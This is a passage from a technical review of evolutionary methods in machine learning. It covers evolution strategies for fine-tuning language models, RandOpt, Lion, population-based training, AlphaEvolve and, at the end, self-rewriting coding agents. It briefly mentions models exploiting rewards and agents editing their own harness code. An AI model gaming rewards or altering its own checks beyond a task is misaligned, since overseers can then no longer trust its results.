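These experiments mostly use RWKV-7, a recurrent language model. Its memory use stays fixed as the text grows longer, while a Transformer's increases, so more copies of the model fit on a GPU. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one GPU, EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers at a time, compared with 64 for GRPO. After the same training time, EGGROLL solved 35 per cent of Countdown puzzles and GRPO solved 23 per cent. EGGROLL also did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. In that test it generated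 8,192 answers at a time, compared with 256 for GRPO.

Matching hardware and time is a reasonable way to compare methods for someone with a fixed number of GPUs. If each update used one full batch, though, EGGROLL learned from about 11 times as many answers as GRPO on Countdown and 24 times as many on GSM8K. EGGROLL's advantage also depends partly on the choice of model. On Qwen models, which are Transformers, Sarkar and colleagues report only similar performance to GRPO.

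In their largest experiment, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its accuracy rose from 13 to 30 per cent on AIME 2024, from 7 to 33 per cent on AIME 2025, and from 11 to 13 per cent on another competition, HMMT 2025. They did not run GRPO for comparison because they judged that the extra memory for the Adam optimizer made it infeasible in this setting. They did compare the methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, where EGGROLL performed better after training on 128 GPUs. The paper gives the length of that run as 24 hours in one place and 12 in another. They also chose the best saved version by its score on AIME 2024, so its result on that test is probably too high.

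EGGROLL can also train models that are awkward to train with gradient methods. Sarkar and colleagues compressed a 7-billion-parameter model to 8-bit integers, after which it could not solve any GSM8K problems. They then used EGGROLL to bring its predictions closer to those of the uncompressed model, and the compressed model could solve some of the problems again.

### How strong were the gradient baselines?

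Comparisons with reinforcement learning can vary widely depending on how it is implemented. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the GRPO versions brought Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to between 47 and 51 per cent on Countdown. In *Neural Thickets*, GRPO left the same model at 10.0 per cent, slightly below its starting score of 10.8. The evolution strategy scored about 60 per cent in both, so its lead over GRPO was about 50 points in *Neural Thickets* but only about 10 in Qiu and colleagues' experiments.

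Gan and Isola also say they gave all methods equal training computation, but by their own formulas and published settings, PPO received about half as much as the evolution strategy. GRPO received either 0.8 or 6.5 times as much as the evolution strategy, depending on whether its batch size of 1,024 refers to answers or questions.

The evidence suggests that evolution strategies are competitive with reinforcement learning for fine-tuning models of up to about 14 billion parameters, but it does not show that they are better in general. Their largest leads come from comparisons in which the researchers trained the gradient-based models themselves, and they had no lead over the best published mathematics model.

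### One attempt or thirty-two

Ba and colleagues, who found that larger models needed smaller populations, also compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, giving both the same amount of computation. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. GRPO improved pass@1 more, while the evolution strategy improved pass@16 and pass@32 more.

A model can lead on one of these measures and trail on the other. Suppose model A always solves the same 60 per cent of problems and none of the others. Model B has a 90 per cent chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of the set, and a 10 per cent chance for each problem in the other half. Model A leads on pass@1, by 60 per cent to 50. With 16 attempts per problem, model B solves about 91 per cent of problems, while model A still solves 60 per cent.

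Ba and colleagues' result would make sense if GRPO tends to concentrate a model's probability on answers that were already likely, while evolution leaves more variety. Which method is better depends on the use. Pass@1 matters more to someone who wants a single reliable answer, and pass@32 is more relevant when a program can quickly check every attempt, as it can with a formal proof or code that has to pass tests. Pass@32 is a poor measure of accuracy if nobody can tell which of the 32 answers is right.

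The difference may also come more from the choice of reward than from evolution itself. Sarkar and colleagues show that EGGROLL can use pass@k directly as its score, which they describe as difficult for GRPO.

### The dispute over forgetting

Fine-tuning a model for one task can damage its other abilities, an effect called forgetting. A January 2026 paper reported forgetting in language models fine-tuned with evolution strategies. Ba and colleagues responded in August that the cause was overfitting, meaning the model had learned peculiarities of its training problems that don't apply elsewhere.

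If overfitting causes the forgetting, it has familiar remedies, such as using more varied problems or stopping earlier. But the cause could also be the sideways drift that comes with small populations. Drifting in directions that don't affect the training score may still damage other abilities, and training on that score wouldn't correct the damage. If drift were the main cause, forgetting would grow with the number of steps even with plenty of training problems. An experiment that varied the number of steps and the number of problems separately could distinguish between the explanations.

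Qiu and colleagues' brevity experiment gives some support to the more optimistic view, since the evolved model's output probabilities stayed closer to the original's than the GRPO-trained model's did. They also suggest that evolution is less likely to remove a model's ethical guardrails, but they infer this from its resistance to reward exploits and did not test the guardrails. A model can answer ordinary questions much as before and still have lost something that those questions don't test.

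### How many nearby models are better

Gan and Isola took a different approach to explaining why 30 copies are enough. They asked how often a single random change to a pretrained model improves it. They define solution density as the probability that a randomly perturbed model beats the original by at least some margin m:

δ(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

Here θ is the list of pretrained weights, s is the score on a task, and ε is random noise added to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If 30 of 1,000 perturbed models improve accuracy by at least five points, the density for a five-point margin is 0.03.

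Gan and Isola measured the density of good solutions around Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that it rose steadily with size. On GSM8K, the share of perturbed models that at least matched the original rose from about zero for the smallest model to 64 per cent for the largest. On Countdown, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent. They call the surroundings of a large pretrained model a thicket because good solutions are dense there, and compare the surroundings of a small one to a haystack containing a needle.

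The trend would run the other way if each added parameter made the search harder. But the larger models also started out better, so the trend combines the effects of size and ability.

The improved models were usually specialists. Gan and Isola tested 500 perturbed models on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that changes that helped on one task often hurt others. The perturbed models' rankings on different tasks also became less alike as model size increased. This matters to the forgetting dispute because an evolution strategy builds its updates from such changes, and a score based on only one task does not penalize changes that damage the others.

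### RandOpt: guessing and voting

If good models are common near the pretrained weights, it should be possible to find them without step-by-step training. Gan and Isola tested this with RandOpt, which makes 5,000 models by randomly changing the pretrained weights, scores each on 200 training problems, and keeps the best 50. For a new question, all 50 models answer and RandOpt uses their most common answer. The 5,000 evaluations don't depend on each other, so they can all run at the same time.

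RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy in most tests, which used models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On Countdown with Llama 3.1, it reached 63.6 per cent, compared with 60.3 per cent for the evolution strategy. The two methods used almost the same number of evaluations. The evolution strategy used 5,010, scoring 30 copies of the model in each of 167 steps.

However, every question then takes 50 times as much computation to answer, and PPO and GRPO got only one attempt each in the comparison. When Gan and Isola also used a vote over 50 answers for PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy, all three improved, to about 79 per cent in one experiment on Countdown. A single model chosen by RandOpt still beat the original model but did much worse than RandOpt's vote.

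Training one model on answers from the 50 models removed most of the extra computation. On GSM8K, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79.8 to 84.3 per cent, compared with 87.1 per cent for the full vote. This step used ordinary gradient training, so the single-model version is not gradient-free.

Some of the improvement was also superficial. The GSM8K checker requires the answer in a particular format and marks a correct number in the wrong place as an error. Gan and Isola analysed the gains of one 3-billion-parameter model and found that 19.0 percentage points came from fixing the format and 12.3 from getting the right number where the original model had got it wrong. A large part of GRPO's gain on the same model also came from formatting, which weakens the evidence that either method improved reasoning.

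### The same gains without changing the weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues asked whether RandOpt's gains depended on the neighbourhood of the weights. They reproduced the gains and then perturbed less and less of the model. Perturbing only one layer recovered much of the improvement.

They then left the weights alone and changed the scores that the model gives to every possible next token, adding a fixed random number to each. One version of the model might slightly favour the word "therefore", for example, and another might avoid it slightly. As in RandOpt, they tested many such versions, kept the best 50 and let them vote. They also tried voting alone, in which the original model answers each question 50 times with some randomness. The table shows the results in per cent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with 5,000 guesses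 for RandOpt and 1,000 for the random token preferences.

| Task | Original model | Voting alone | RandOpt | Random token preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 49.8 | 48.3 | 52.5 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 64.3 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 73.2 |

With equal numbers of guesses, RandOpt and the random token preferences were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better on three of the other six. Voting alone also explains most of RandOpt's gain on this model. Gan and Isola had included voting as a baseline, but it reached only 66.8 per cent in their Countdown test, compared with the 92.1 per cent that Dufour and colleagues obtained.

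Selection still helped weaker models, whose unfiltered answers are often wrong. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at most 34.3 per cent with voting alone and 37.4 per cent with RandOpt. On a chemistry test, RandOpt raised the same model's score from below 7 per cent with voting alone to 24.9 per cent, but mainly by choosing the most common category in 76 per cent of cases. Always choosing that category would have scored 31.9 per cent.

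These results undermine the claim that RandOpt needs nearby experts. However, Dufour and colleagues note that such experts may still exist, and they tested no models larger than 7 billion parameters. The results also don't explain Qiu and colleagues' gains, which can't come from voting because their evolution strategy produces one model that answers each question once.

Dufour and colleagues also tested a "model soup", which averages the weights of several models into one. It scored 68.4 per cent on Countdown, only slightly above the original model's 66.6, and 62.0 per cent on MATH-500, slightly below the original. A single step of an evolution strategy also moves towards an average of good perturbations, so the much larger gains from evolution strategies probably come from repeating that step many times.

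### What pretraining had already done

The success of evolution strategies on large language models could mean that evolution scales well to billions of parameters, or that gradient-based pretraining had already solved the hard part of the problem and left a part that many methods can solve. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation.

RandOpt scored close to zero at every model size when it started from random weights. It also failed on a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, and its gains grew quickly only once models reached about 1.5 billion. Gan and Isola reproduced the contrast between untrained and pretrained models in a small network that predicted the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 random changes produced a good continuation of a straight line. After pretraining on a mixture of straight lines, waves and other shapes, some did. After pretraining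 on straight lines alone, the network was already so good at the task that random changes did not improve it.

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, November 2026) reports that a pretrained model needs little change to perform better on tasks. Its method adds a list of numbers to the model's internal signals at each layer, the same for every input, and trains only those numbers. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weight matrices, reached 74.5 per cent. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the simpler method trained about 40,000 numbers and LoRA trained 9.2 million.

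Since the added numbers are the same for every question, they can't contain the answers to particular questions. Any difference between two answers has to come from computation the model could already do. Gröger and colleagues also tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its training, and found that fine-tuning could bring out an ability only once pretraining had created it. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, their method could raise accuracy on text classification from 57 to 86 per cent. On science questions and several other kinds of task, it did no better than always giving the most common answer until the model had been trained on 105 billion tokens.

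They explain thickets in the same way. For each task there is a region of internal states in which the model performs well, and a random change to the weights sometimes moves the model into it. Random search was more likely to succeed on behaviours with wider regions, as this explanation predicts. It found an improved model in 17 per cent of cases in the quarter with the widest regions and in none in the quarter with the narrowest. But in 10 of the 18 models, it found no improvement on any of the nine behaviours they tried, such as answering in a given language or returning only the last word of the input. Gradient training could produce these behaviours, so even a pretrained model does not have good solutions nearby for every task.

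An evolution strategy does more than guess at random, and its large gains on Sudoku show that repeated small steps can greatly improve a model. But the small integer network trained from scratch benefited from far larger populations, which fits the explanation based on pretraining.

A better test of evolution itself would be to teach a pretrained model something it could not already know, such as an arbitrary table matching 10,000 words with 10,000 others. Such a table holds roughly 120,000 bits of information. A score that counts correct answers out of 200 carries fewer than eight bits, so the 5,010 scorings in Gan and Isola's evolution runs could provide at most about 38,000 bits. Those runs therefore could not have taught a model the table, however well they improved its arithmetic. Supervised gradient training does not have this limit, because each example includes the correct word.

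## Evolution as a designer of architectures, learning rules and programs

A few thousand fitness scores can't teach a model a long table of arbitrary facts, but they may be enough to choose a good design. Evolution can then search for the design in an outer loop, while gradient descent trains each candidate's weights in an inner loop.

### What the outer loop costs

The compute needed for the search is the number of candidates multiplied by the compute needed to train each one. Suppose a network takes 10,000 GPU-hours to train, and a team wants to try 1,000 designs for it. Training them all at full size would take 10 million GPU-hours. The team therefore trains a small version of each design on a simplified task, called a proxy task. If this takes 10 GPU-hours per design, the search takes 10,000 GPU-hours, the same as one full training run.

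If the winning design cuts the compute needed for full-size training by 10 per cent, it saves 1,000 GPU-hours per run, and after ten runs it has saved as much compute as the search used. But this only works if the design that wins on the proxy task is also better at full size.

### Koza's human-competitive results

Genetic programming needs no inner loop when a simulator can score a candidate directly, as it can for an electrical circuit. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, lists 76 results that he considers competitive with human work. Each result must meet at least one of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention or performing comparably to human-written programs in a competition.

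The criteria are broad. The list includes a football-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones, a rediscovery of an electrical filter patented in 1917, and controller designs that earned Koza and two colleagues a new patent. Genetic programming did more than copy earlier inventions. When it reproduced the functions of six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001, only one of its designs infringed the original patent.

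Koza also claims that the results became more substantial as computing power grew. *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence* describes this progress as "in synchrony with" five roughly tenfold increases in computer time. The table shows the machines his group used.

| Machine | Period | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results | Most advanced kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
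| Serial LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64-node transputer | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | 20th-century patented inventions |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits complete with physical layout |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | 21st-century patented inventions |

The fifth increase came from running the last machine for about a month, roughly nine times longer than usual, which produced two patentable inventions. Koza puts the total increase in computing power at 130,660 times.

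These figures don't establish a scaling law, which would predict how a measured quantity changes with computation. The number of results doesn't rise steadily with speed. The Parsytec and the Pentium machine each produced 12 results, but if each ran continuously, the Parsytec performed about 800 petacycles (800 × 10¹⁵ processor cycles) and the Pentium machine about 22,000.

Koza's claim is mainly about quality, and the later results may well have been harder to achieve. But a patent's date is a poor measure of how hard the invention is to find, and the figures don't compare runs on the same problem with different amounts of computation. His group presumably also improved its software and gained experience over those 15 years. Koza warns that computer time is hard to compare across machines and problems, and claims only that progress and computing power are "broadly correlated".

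He predicted that an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes a decade later, and expected faster computers to produce more complex results. Faster computers shorten the old runs, but predicting more complex results would require knowing how much more computation the search needs as designs become more complex.

### Evolved architectures and the random-search objection

By the late 2010s, researchers at Google were using evolution to design neural networks and gradient descent to train them. Esteban Real and his co-workers evolved image classifiers in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017) and *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2019). David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le applied evolution to the Transformer in *The Evolved Transformer* (2019).

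The 2019 image-classifier work used a simple procedure called regularized evolution, which later projects adopted. In each cycle, the program picks a few candidates at random, copies the best of them with a mutation, and adds the copy to the population. It then removes the oldest candidate, even if that candidate has the best score. A design that scored well by luck therefore disappears unless its descendants also do well.

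The Evolved Transformer project added "hurdles", which stop a candidate's training early if its accuracy is too low. This reduces the average training per candidate, which is the other factor in the total computation. In a later project, a version of this technique saved 75 per cent of the computation.

These searches built networks from layers that experts had already designed. Many other architecture searches of the period looked only for the structure of one block, which the program then repeated to make a whole network.

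Li and Talwalkar (2019) objected that random search does nearly as well in such spaces. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) agree in *AutoML-Zero*, and cite several comparisons in which advanced methods were often only marginally better than random search over the same designs. They explain that people had built the search spaces to be dense with good solutions. If one design in ten is excellent, 50 random tries have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, so selection adds little.

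Gradient descent also competed with evolution at designing architectures. Real and colleagues note that within two years, the hardware needed for comparable architecture searches fell from hundreds of GPUs to one. The one-GPU method, DARTS, replaces each choice between components with an adjustable mixture of them, so gradient descent can search over designs as well as weights.

### AutoML-Zero: evolving the learning algorithm

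Real and colleagues answered the objection with a search space in which good designs are very rare. Their system, AutoML-Zero, evolves complete learning algorithms, each made of three short programs. One sets up the memory, one makes predictions, and one updates the memory after each training example. The programs can use 65 basic mathematical operations, which don't include derivatives, so any gradient calculation has to evolve.

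Even for fitting a linear relationship, only about one random program in ten million outperformed a standard hand-written method. Evolution found such programs five times as often as random search. Its advantage grew on harder tasks, and random search found none when the relationship was nonlinear.

In the best-known experiment, Real and colleagues generated training data with a neural network and had evolution search for an algorithm that could reproduce the network's behaviour. When they scored candidates on a single task, evolution wrote the correct weights directly into the program. With up to 100 tasks, each needing different weights, it instead found a two-layer network and the backpropagation code to train it. Evolution can therefore produce at least a small gradient-based learner when no fixed set of weights works for every task.

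Real and colleagues ran their searches on 1,000 processor cores, normally for five days. They don't give the total number of candidate algorithms, but at their top reported speed of 10,000 per second per core, it would be 4.3 trillion. The true number was probably much lower, because testing a candidate on 100 tasks takes far longer than testing it on one.

Real and colleagues also helped this search considerably by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent needs and by fixing the length of each program in advance. In a second experiment, they removed most of these restrictions, started from empty programs and used 10,000 cores. The task was to tell pairs of image categories apart. The best algorithm reached 84.06 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with 82.22 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned with the same total computation.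 It also beat that network on three other image collections.

The winning algorithm used several known techniques, such as rescaling the gradient to a standard length and combining the weights from different stages of training. Evolution also adapted algorithms to the training time available. When training had to be fast, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate (the size of each training step) that shrank over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training could take longer. Crossover didn't help in preliminary tests.

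Even so, the result was far behind the image classifiers of its time. The system processed one example at a time and couldn't represent convolution, a standard component of image networks. The researchers also had to repair some of the evolved programs. A program might compute its learning rate from a quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the small proxy tasks, then fail on larger tasks. They then had to find the line that computed the rate and replace it with a constant they could tune.

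AutoML-Zero answers the random-search objection by showing that selection matters when good designs are rare. But finding those designs requires testing so many candidates that each one can receive only a little training.

### Lion: an evolved optimizer

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) searched for a better optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The researchers gave their programs the gradient, so evolution didn't have to discover it, and started the population from AdamW, the version of Adam that is standard for most networks.

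Scoring one program took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. Each search ran on 100 chips for about three days and produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs. About 90 per cent of these duplicated earlier ones, so each search tested 20,000 to 30,000. Repeated searches brought the total to about 3,000 chip-days. The training runs that Chen and colleagues cared about could be more than 10,000 times larger than the proxy task. Testing every program at that size would have taken 30 million chip-days, or a year on about 80,000 chips.

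Chen and colleagues checked 50 searches against tasks about 500 times larger than the proxy tasks. In half of the searches, performance on the larger tasks began to fall early on while the proxy scores kept rising. They therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks and discarded those that fell behind. They also simplified the winning program by hand, removing an unnecessary arcsine and hyperbolic cosine.

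The final optimizer, Lion, updates each weight w using its gradient g and a running average of past gradients, m:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η × (sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here η is the learning rate and λ controls a steady pull of the weights towards zero. The sign of c is +1 or −1, so apart from that pull, every weight moves the same distance regardless of the size of its gradient. Lion stores one extra number per weight, while AdamW stores two.

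Lion did best on images. One vision model reached 77.44 per cent accuracy with Lion and 75.48 per cent with AdamW. The gap shrank to 0.65 percentage points when training used strongly altered copies of the images, a common way to get more training examples from a dataset. Lion was 1.5 to 2 times faster than AdamW at training some language models with up to 731 million parameters. But models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, predicted text no better with Lion than with Adafactor, another hand-designed optimizer, although their average scores on language tasks were slightly higher with Lion.

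Chen and colleagues also compared evolution with random search and with tuning only the constants in AdamW. Both did much worse, even with four times the computation. However, the random search generated programs from scratch, while evolution started from AdamW. Neither comparison separates the benefit of selection from the benefit of starting with a good optimizer and being free to rewrite it. Applying random mutations to AdamW without selection would have been a better test.

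*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls this kind of search inefficient, citing Lion's 30,000 evaluations for a single search, and leaves it out of its experiments. Each evaluation takes more computation in reinforcement learning because the system has to act in a simulated environment. Programs with different structures are also hard to run together on a GPU, unlike copies of one network with different weights.

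*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports another evolved optimizer that beats Adam on image benchmarks and, like Lion, uses sign-based updates. This is weak evidence that it would beat Adam on language models, because Lion's advantage changed with the task. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends testing discovered optimizers especially carefully across model sizes.

### Which evolved designs are still used

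Lion has the best claim to lasting practical use. By 2023, Google was using it to train the system that predicts clicks on search adverts, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 still treat it as the main example of an evolved optimizer. But it has not made AdamW obsolete. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues still used AdamW for all their experiments in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026).

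The evolved image classifiers and the Evolved Transformer are now mainly of historical interest, and most language models use versions of the hand-designed Transformer. Regularized evolution has stayed useful longer than the networks it first produced. AutoML-Zero used it, as did the search that found Lion. Newer systems often keep the evolutionary outer loop but have a language model propose the changes.

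### Population-based training

All the methods so far train each candidate from scratch, then throw away most of the trained weights. Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids much of this waste by changing the settings while training continues. Several copies of a model train in parallel with different settings, such as the learning rate. Periodically, the weaker copies adopt the weights and settings of stronger ones. The program then changes the adopted settings slightly, for example by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes.

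The search therefore uses the compute of one training run multiplied by the size of the population, however many settings it tries. According to Xu and colleagues, this approach contributed to systems that reached human-level play in the video game Quake III and grandmaster level in StarCraft II.

Xu and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning on language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In the main experiments, eight copies of a model trained in parallel, each on four GPUs. After an evaluation, a copy in the bottom quarter of the population is handled in one of three ways, depending on how far it is behind the best. It may continue unchanged, have its settings altered, or receive a stronger copy's weights and a mix of both copies' settings, which are then altered. Copies are compared after equal running time because some settings make training steps much slower than others.

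For comparison, they trained eight independent copies with fixed settings and the same amount of computation. The table gives test accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the last fifth of training. The "chosen copy" is the one that scored best on a separate validation set.

| Task | Independent, average | Population, average | Independent, chosen copy | Population, chosen copy |
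|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Enigmata) | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Logic puzzles, poor starting settings | 40.9 | 76.4 | 45.9 | 76.7 |
| Mathematics, science and code (Nemotron) | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| App tasks (AppWorld), normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| App tasks (AppWorld), challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

The population always had the higher average, but copying good models onto bad ones raises the average almost automatically. The chosen copy matters more to someone who needs only one model. The population's chosen copy was clearly better in three of the five cases, no better on the puzzles with good starting settings, and four points worse on the harder app tasks.

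Its greatest practical advantage was in recovering from bad settings. On the puzzles, a population that started with poor settings ended with a slightly higher average than independent runs with hand-tuned settings (76.4 compared with 75.4 per cent). Ordinary tuning, in which people adjust the settings between runs, would also have fixed some of the problems. Xu and colleagues compared the population with a simple random search that used the same 2,112 GPU-hours. For the search, they randomly altered the hand-tuned settings of five of the eight copies at the start, then trained all eight independently. The population did better on all three benchmarks they tried, but they didn't run this comparison from the poor starting settings, where the population's advantage was largest.

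Two experiments help explain the gains. With good starting settings on the puzzles, the population did just as well when the settings never changed, so copying weights was enough. With poor starting settings, copying alone reached 70.1 per cent, and changing the settings added six points. On Nemotron, Xu and colleagues also trained new models from scratch using a combination of the population's final settings. These models beat the original independent runs but not the population, so better starting settings explain only part of its advantage.

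Doubling the population from 8 to 16 members raised the best validation score on the puzzles from 80.35 to 82.10 per cent, and the best test score from 79.36 to 80.96. The search covered 363 different configurations with 16 members and 205 with 8. However, Xu and colleagues ran each size only once, and the scores are the highest that any member reached, so the larger population had more chances of a lucky score. With 998 test questions, a score near 80 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The larger population also used twice as much computation, and they didn't test whether eight members could have gained as much by training for twice as long.

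## Evolution with a language model proposing the changes

The search that found Lion made random changes to programs and used selection to keep the few good ones. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly had a language model write the changes instead, while keeping the rest of the loop the same.

### Why random edits fail

The Python line `return sum(xs)/len(xs)` calculates an average. Almost any one-character change to it misspells a name or unbalances a bracket, which stops it from running. Replacing the slash with an asterisk leaves a program that runs but gives wrong answers.

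Useful changes often need several edits at once. To turn this line into a weighted average, a programmer has to add the weights to the function's inputs, the sum and the divisor, and none of these edits helps by itself. Random editing therefore has the same problem described earlier for bit strings, where the wait for k particular bits to flip together grows as nᵏ.

Genetic programming reduces the problem by restricting the programming language and the permitted changes, so that a random change has a reasonable chance of doing something useful. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman and co-authors instead used a "diff model", a language model trained on changes that people had made to code on GitHub. It learned to predict each change from the original file and the programmer's message describing the change. Such a model can make all the edits for a weighted average in one step.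 According to *GAVEL* (2024), which applies a similar method to the rules of games, Lehman and co-authors used the diff model to mutate Python programs in an evolutionary search that keeps good solutions of many different kinds.

Later systems usually prompt a general-purpose language model. Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024) point out in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* that the resulting evolutionary operators differ radically from those of genetic programming, because they draw on patterns the model learned in pretraining. A network trained by gradient descent on human code now guides mutation, which was previously blind.

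### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch (2023) evolved one short Python function at a time. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, a question in combinatorics, and better rules for packing items into bins. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes FunSearch's successor. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the developers' comparison of the two systems, and the table lists the main differences.

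| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Language model samples per search | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors in parallel |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions only | Earlier solutions, background and feedback |
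| Benefit from a larger model | None | Yes |

Suppose a mathematician wants to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length one so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve needs a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. The evaluator is a program that checks that no circles overlap or stick out of the square, then adds up the radii.

AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. In each cycle, it puts some of the better programs in a prompt, together with the problem description and any advice from the user. One of Google's Gemini models then writes a change to the code. AlphaEvolve uses a fast model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ideas. An evaluator runs and scores the new program, and AlphaEvolve adds it to the database if it works and scores well.

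If AlphaEvolve kept only the highest-scoring programs, its database would soon fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two methods for preserving variety. One divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short program and the best long one.

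Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved programs that search for a packing rather than programs that directly output one. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best packing found so far, and its score is the best result it reaches. A call to a language model takes far more computation than testing one arrangement of circles, but a single call can produce a search program that tests millions of arrangements. This is another example of an inner and an outer loop, with the evolved program running the inner search, which is fast and takes little computation per test.

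### What AlphaEvolve has achieved

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a gradient-based optimizer from a minimal skeleton through 15 mutations, and that optimizer found the matrix algorithm.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, when applied to more than 50 open problems in mathematics, matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. Other mathematicians can check directly whether a result such as a matrix algorithm or a packing works.

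The company's engineering results are harder to check from outside. It says a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also says AlphaEvolve sped up one important matrix operation in Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account published a year later, the company lists many more uses, again relying on its own figures and those of its partners:

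- A model that corrects DNA sequencing errors made 30 per cent fewer errors in detecting genetic variants.
- A neural network for planning power flows found workable solutions in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. In Google's *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*, the company describes its power-grid results as coming from simulations.
- Google's Spanner database wrote 20 per cent less excess data to storage.
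- The delivery company FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4 per cent.

Google DeepMind also says that its engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve to design the company's AI chips. According to a July 2026 update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), Google has made the system generally available to its cloud customers. These results show that AlphaEvolve is useful on a wide range of problems, but the May 2026 account doesn't include a failure rate or a comparison with simpler methods using the same resources.

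Georgiev and colleagues give a more balanced picture for mathematics because they also report their failures. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it was good at discovering constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had had time to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

### The effects of model size and expert advice

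Georgiev and colleagues also tested how much AlphaEvolve's performance depends on its language model. On a problem about autocorrelation inequalities, which bound how strongly a function can overlap with a shifted copy of itself, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. But the expensive model cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token, so the cheap model cost less overall and could beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. Searches that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than those that also used cheap ones, perhaps because the cheap models added variety.

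A hint could matter more than the choice of model. In the Nikodym problem, the aim is to find the smallest possible set with a certain property in a grid of q² points. Without help, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out about q × log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without explaining how, and it eventually found several ways to do so. Ignoring constant factors, this would raise the number of points left out of a 100-million-point grid from about 90,000 to a million.

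These experiments kept the evolutionary loop in place throughout, so they can't show how much the loop itself contributes.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model together with ordinary software, called a harness, that lets it read files, run tests and edit programs. The harness is itself a program, so the agent can edit it. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) evolves agents in this way. It begins with one agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each cycle it picks a parent from the archive, the parent adds a suggested feature to its own code, and a coding benchmark measures how well the new agent performs. The system is named after Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, but it relies on test results instead of proof.

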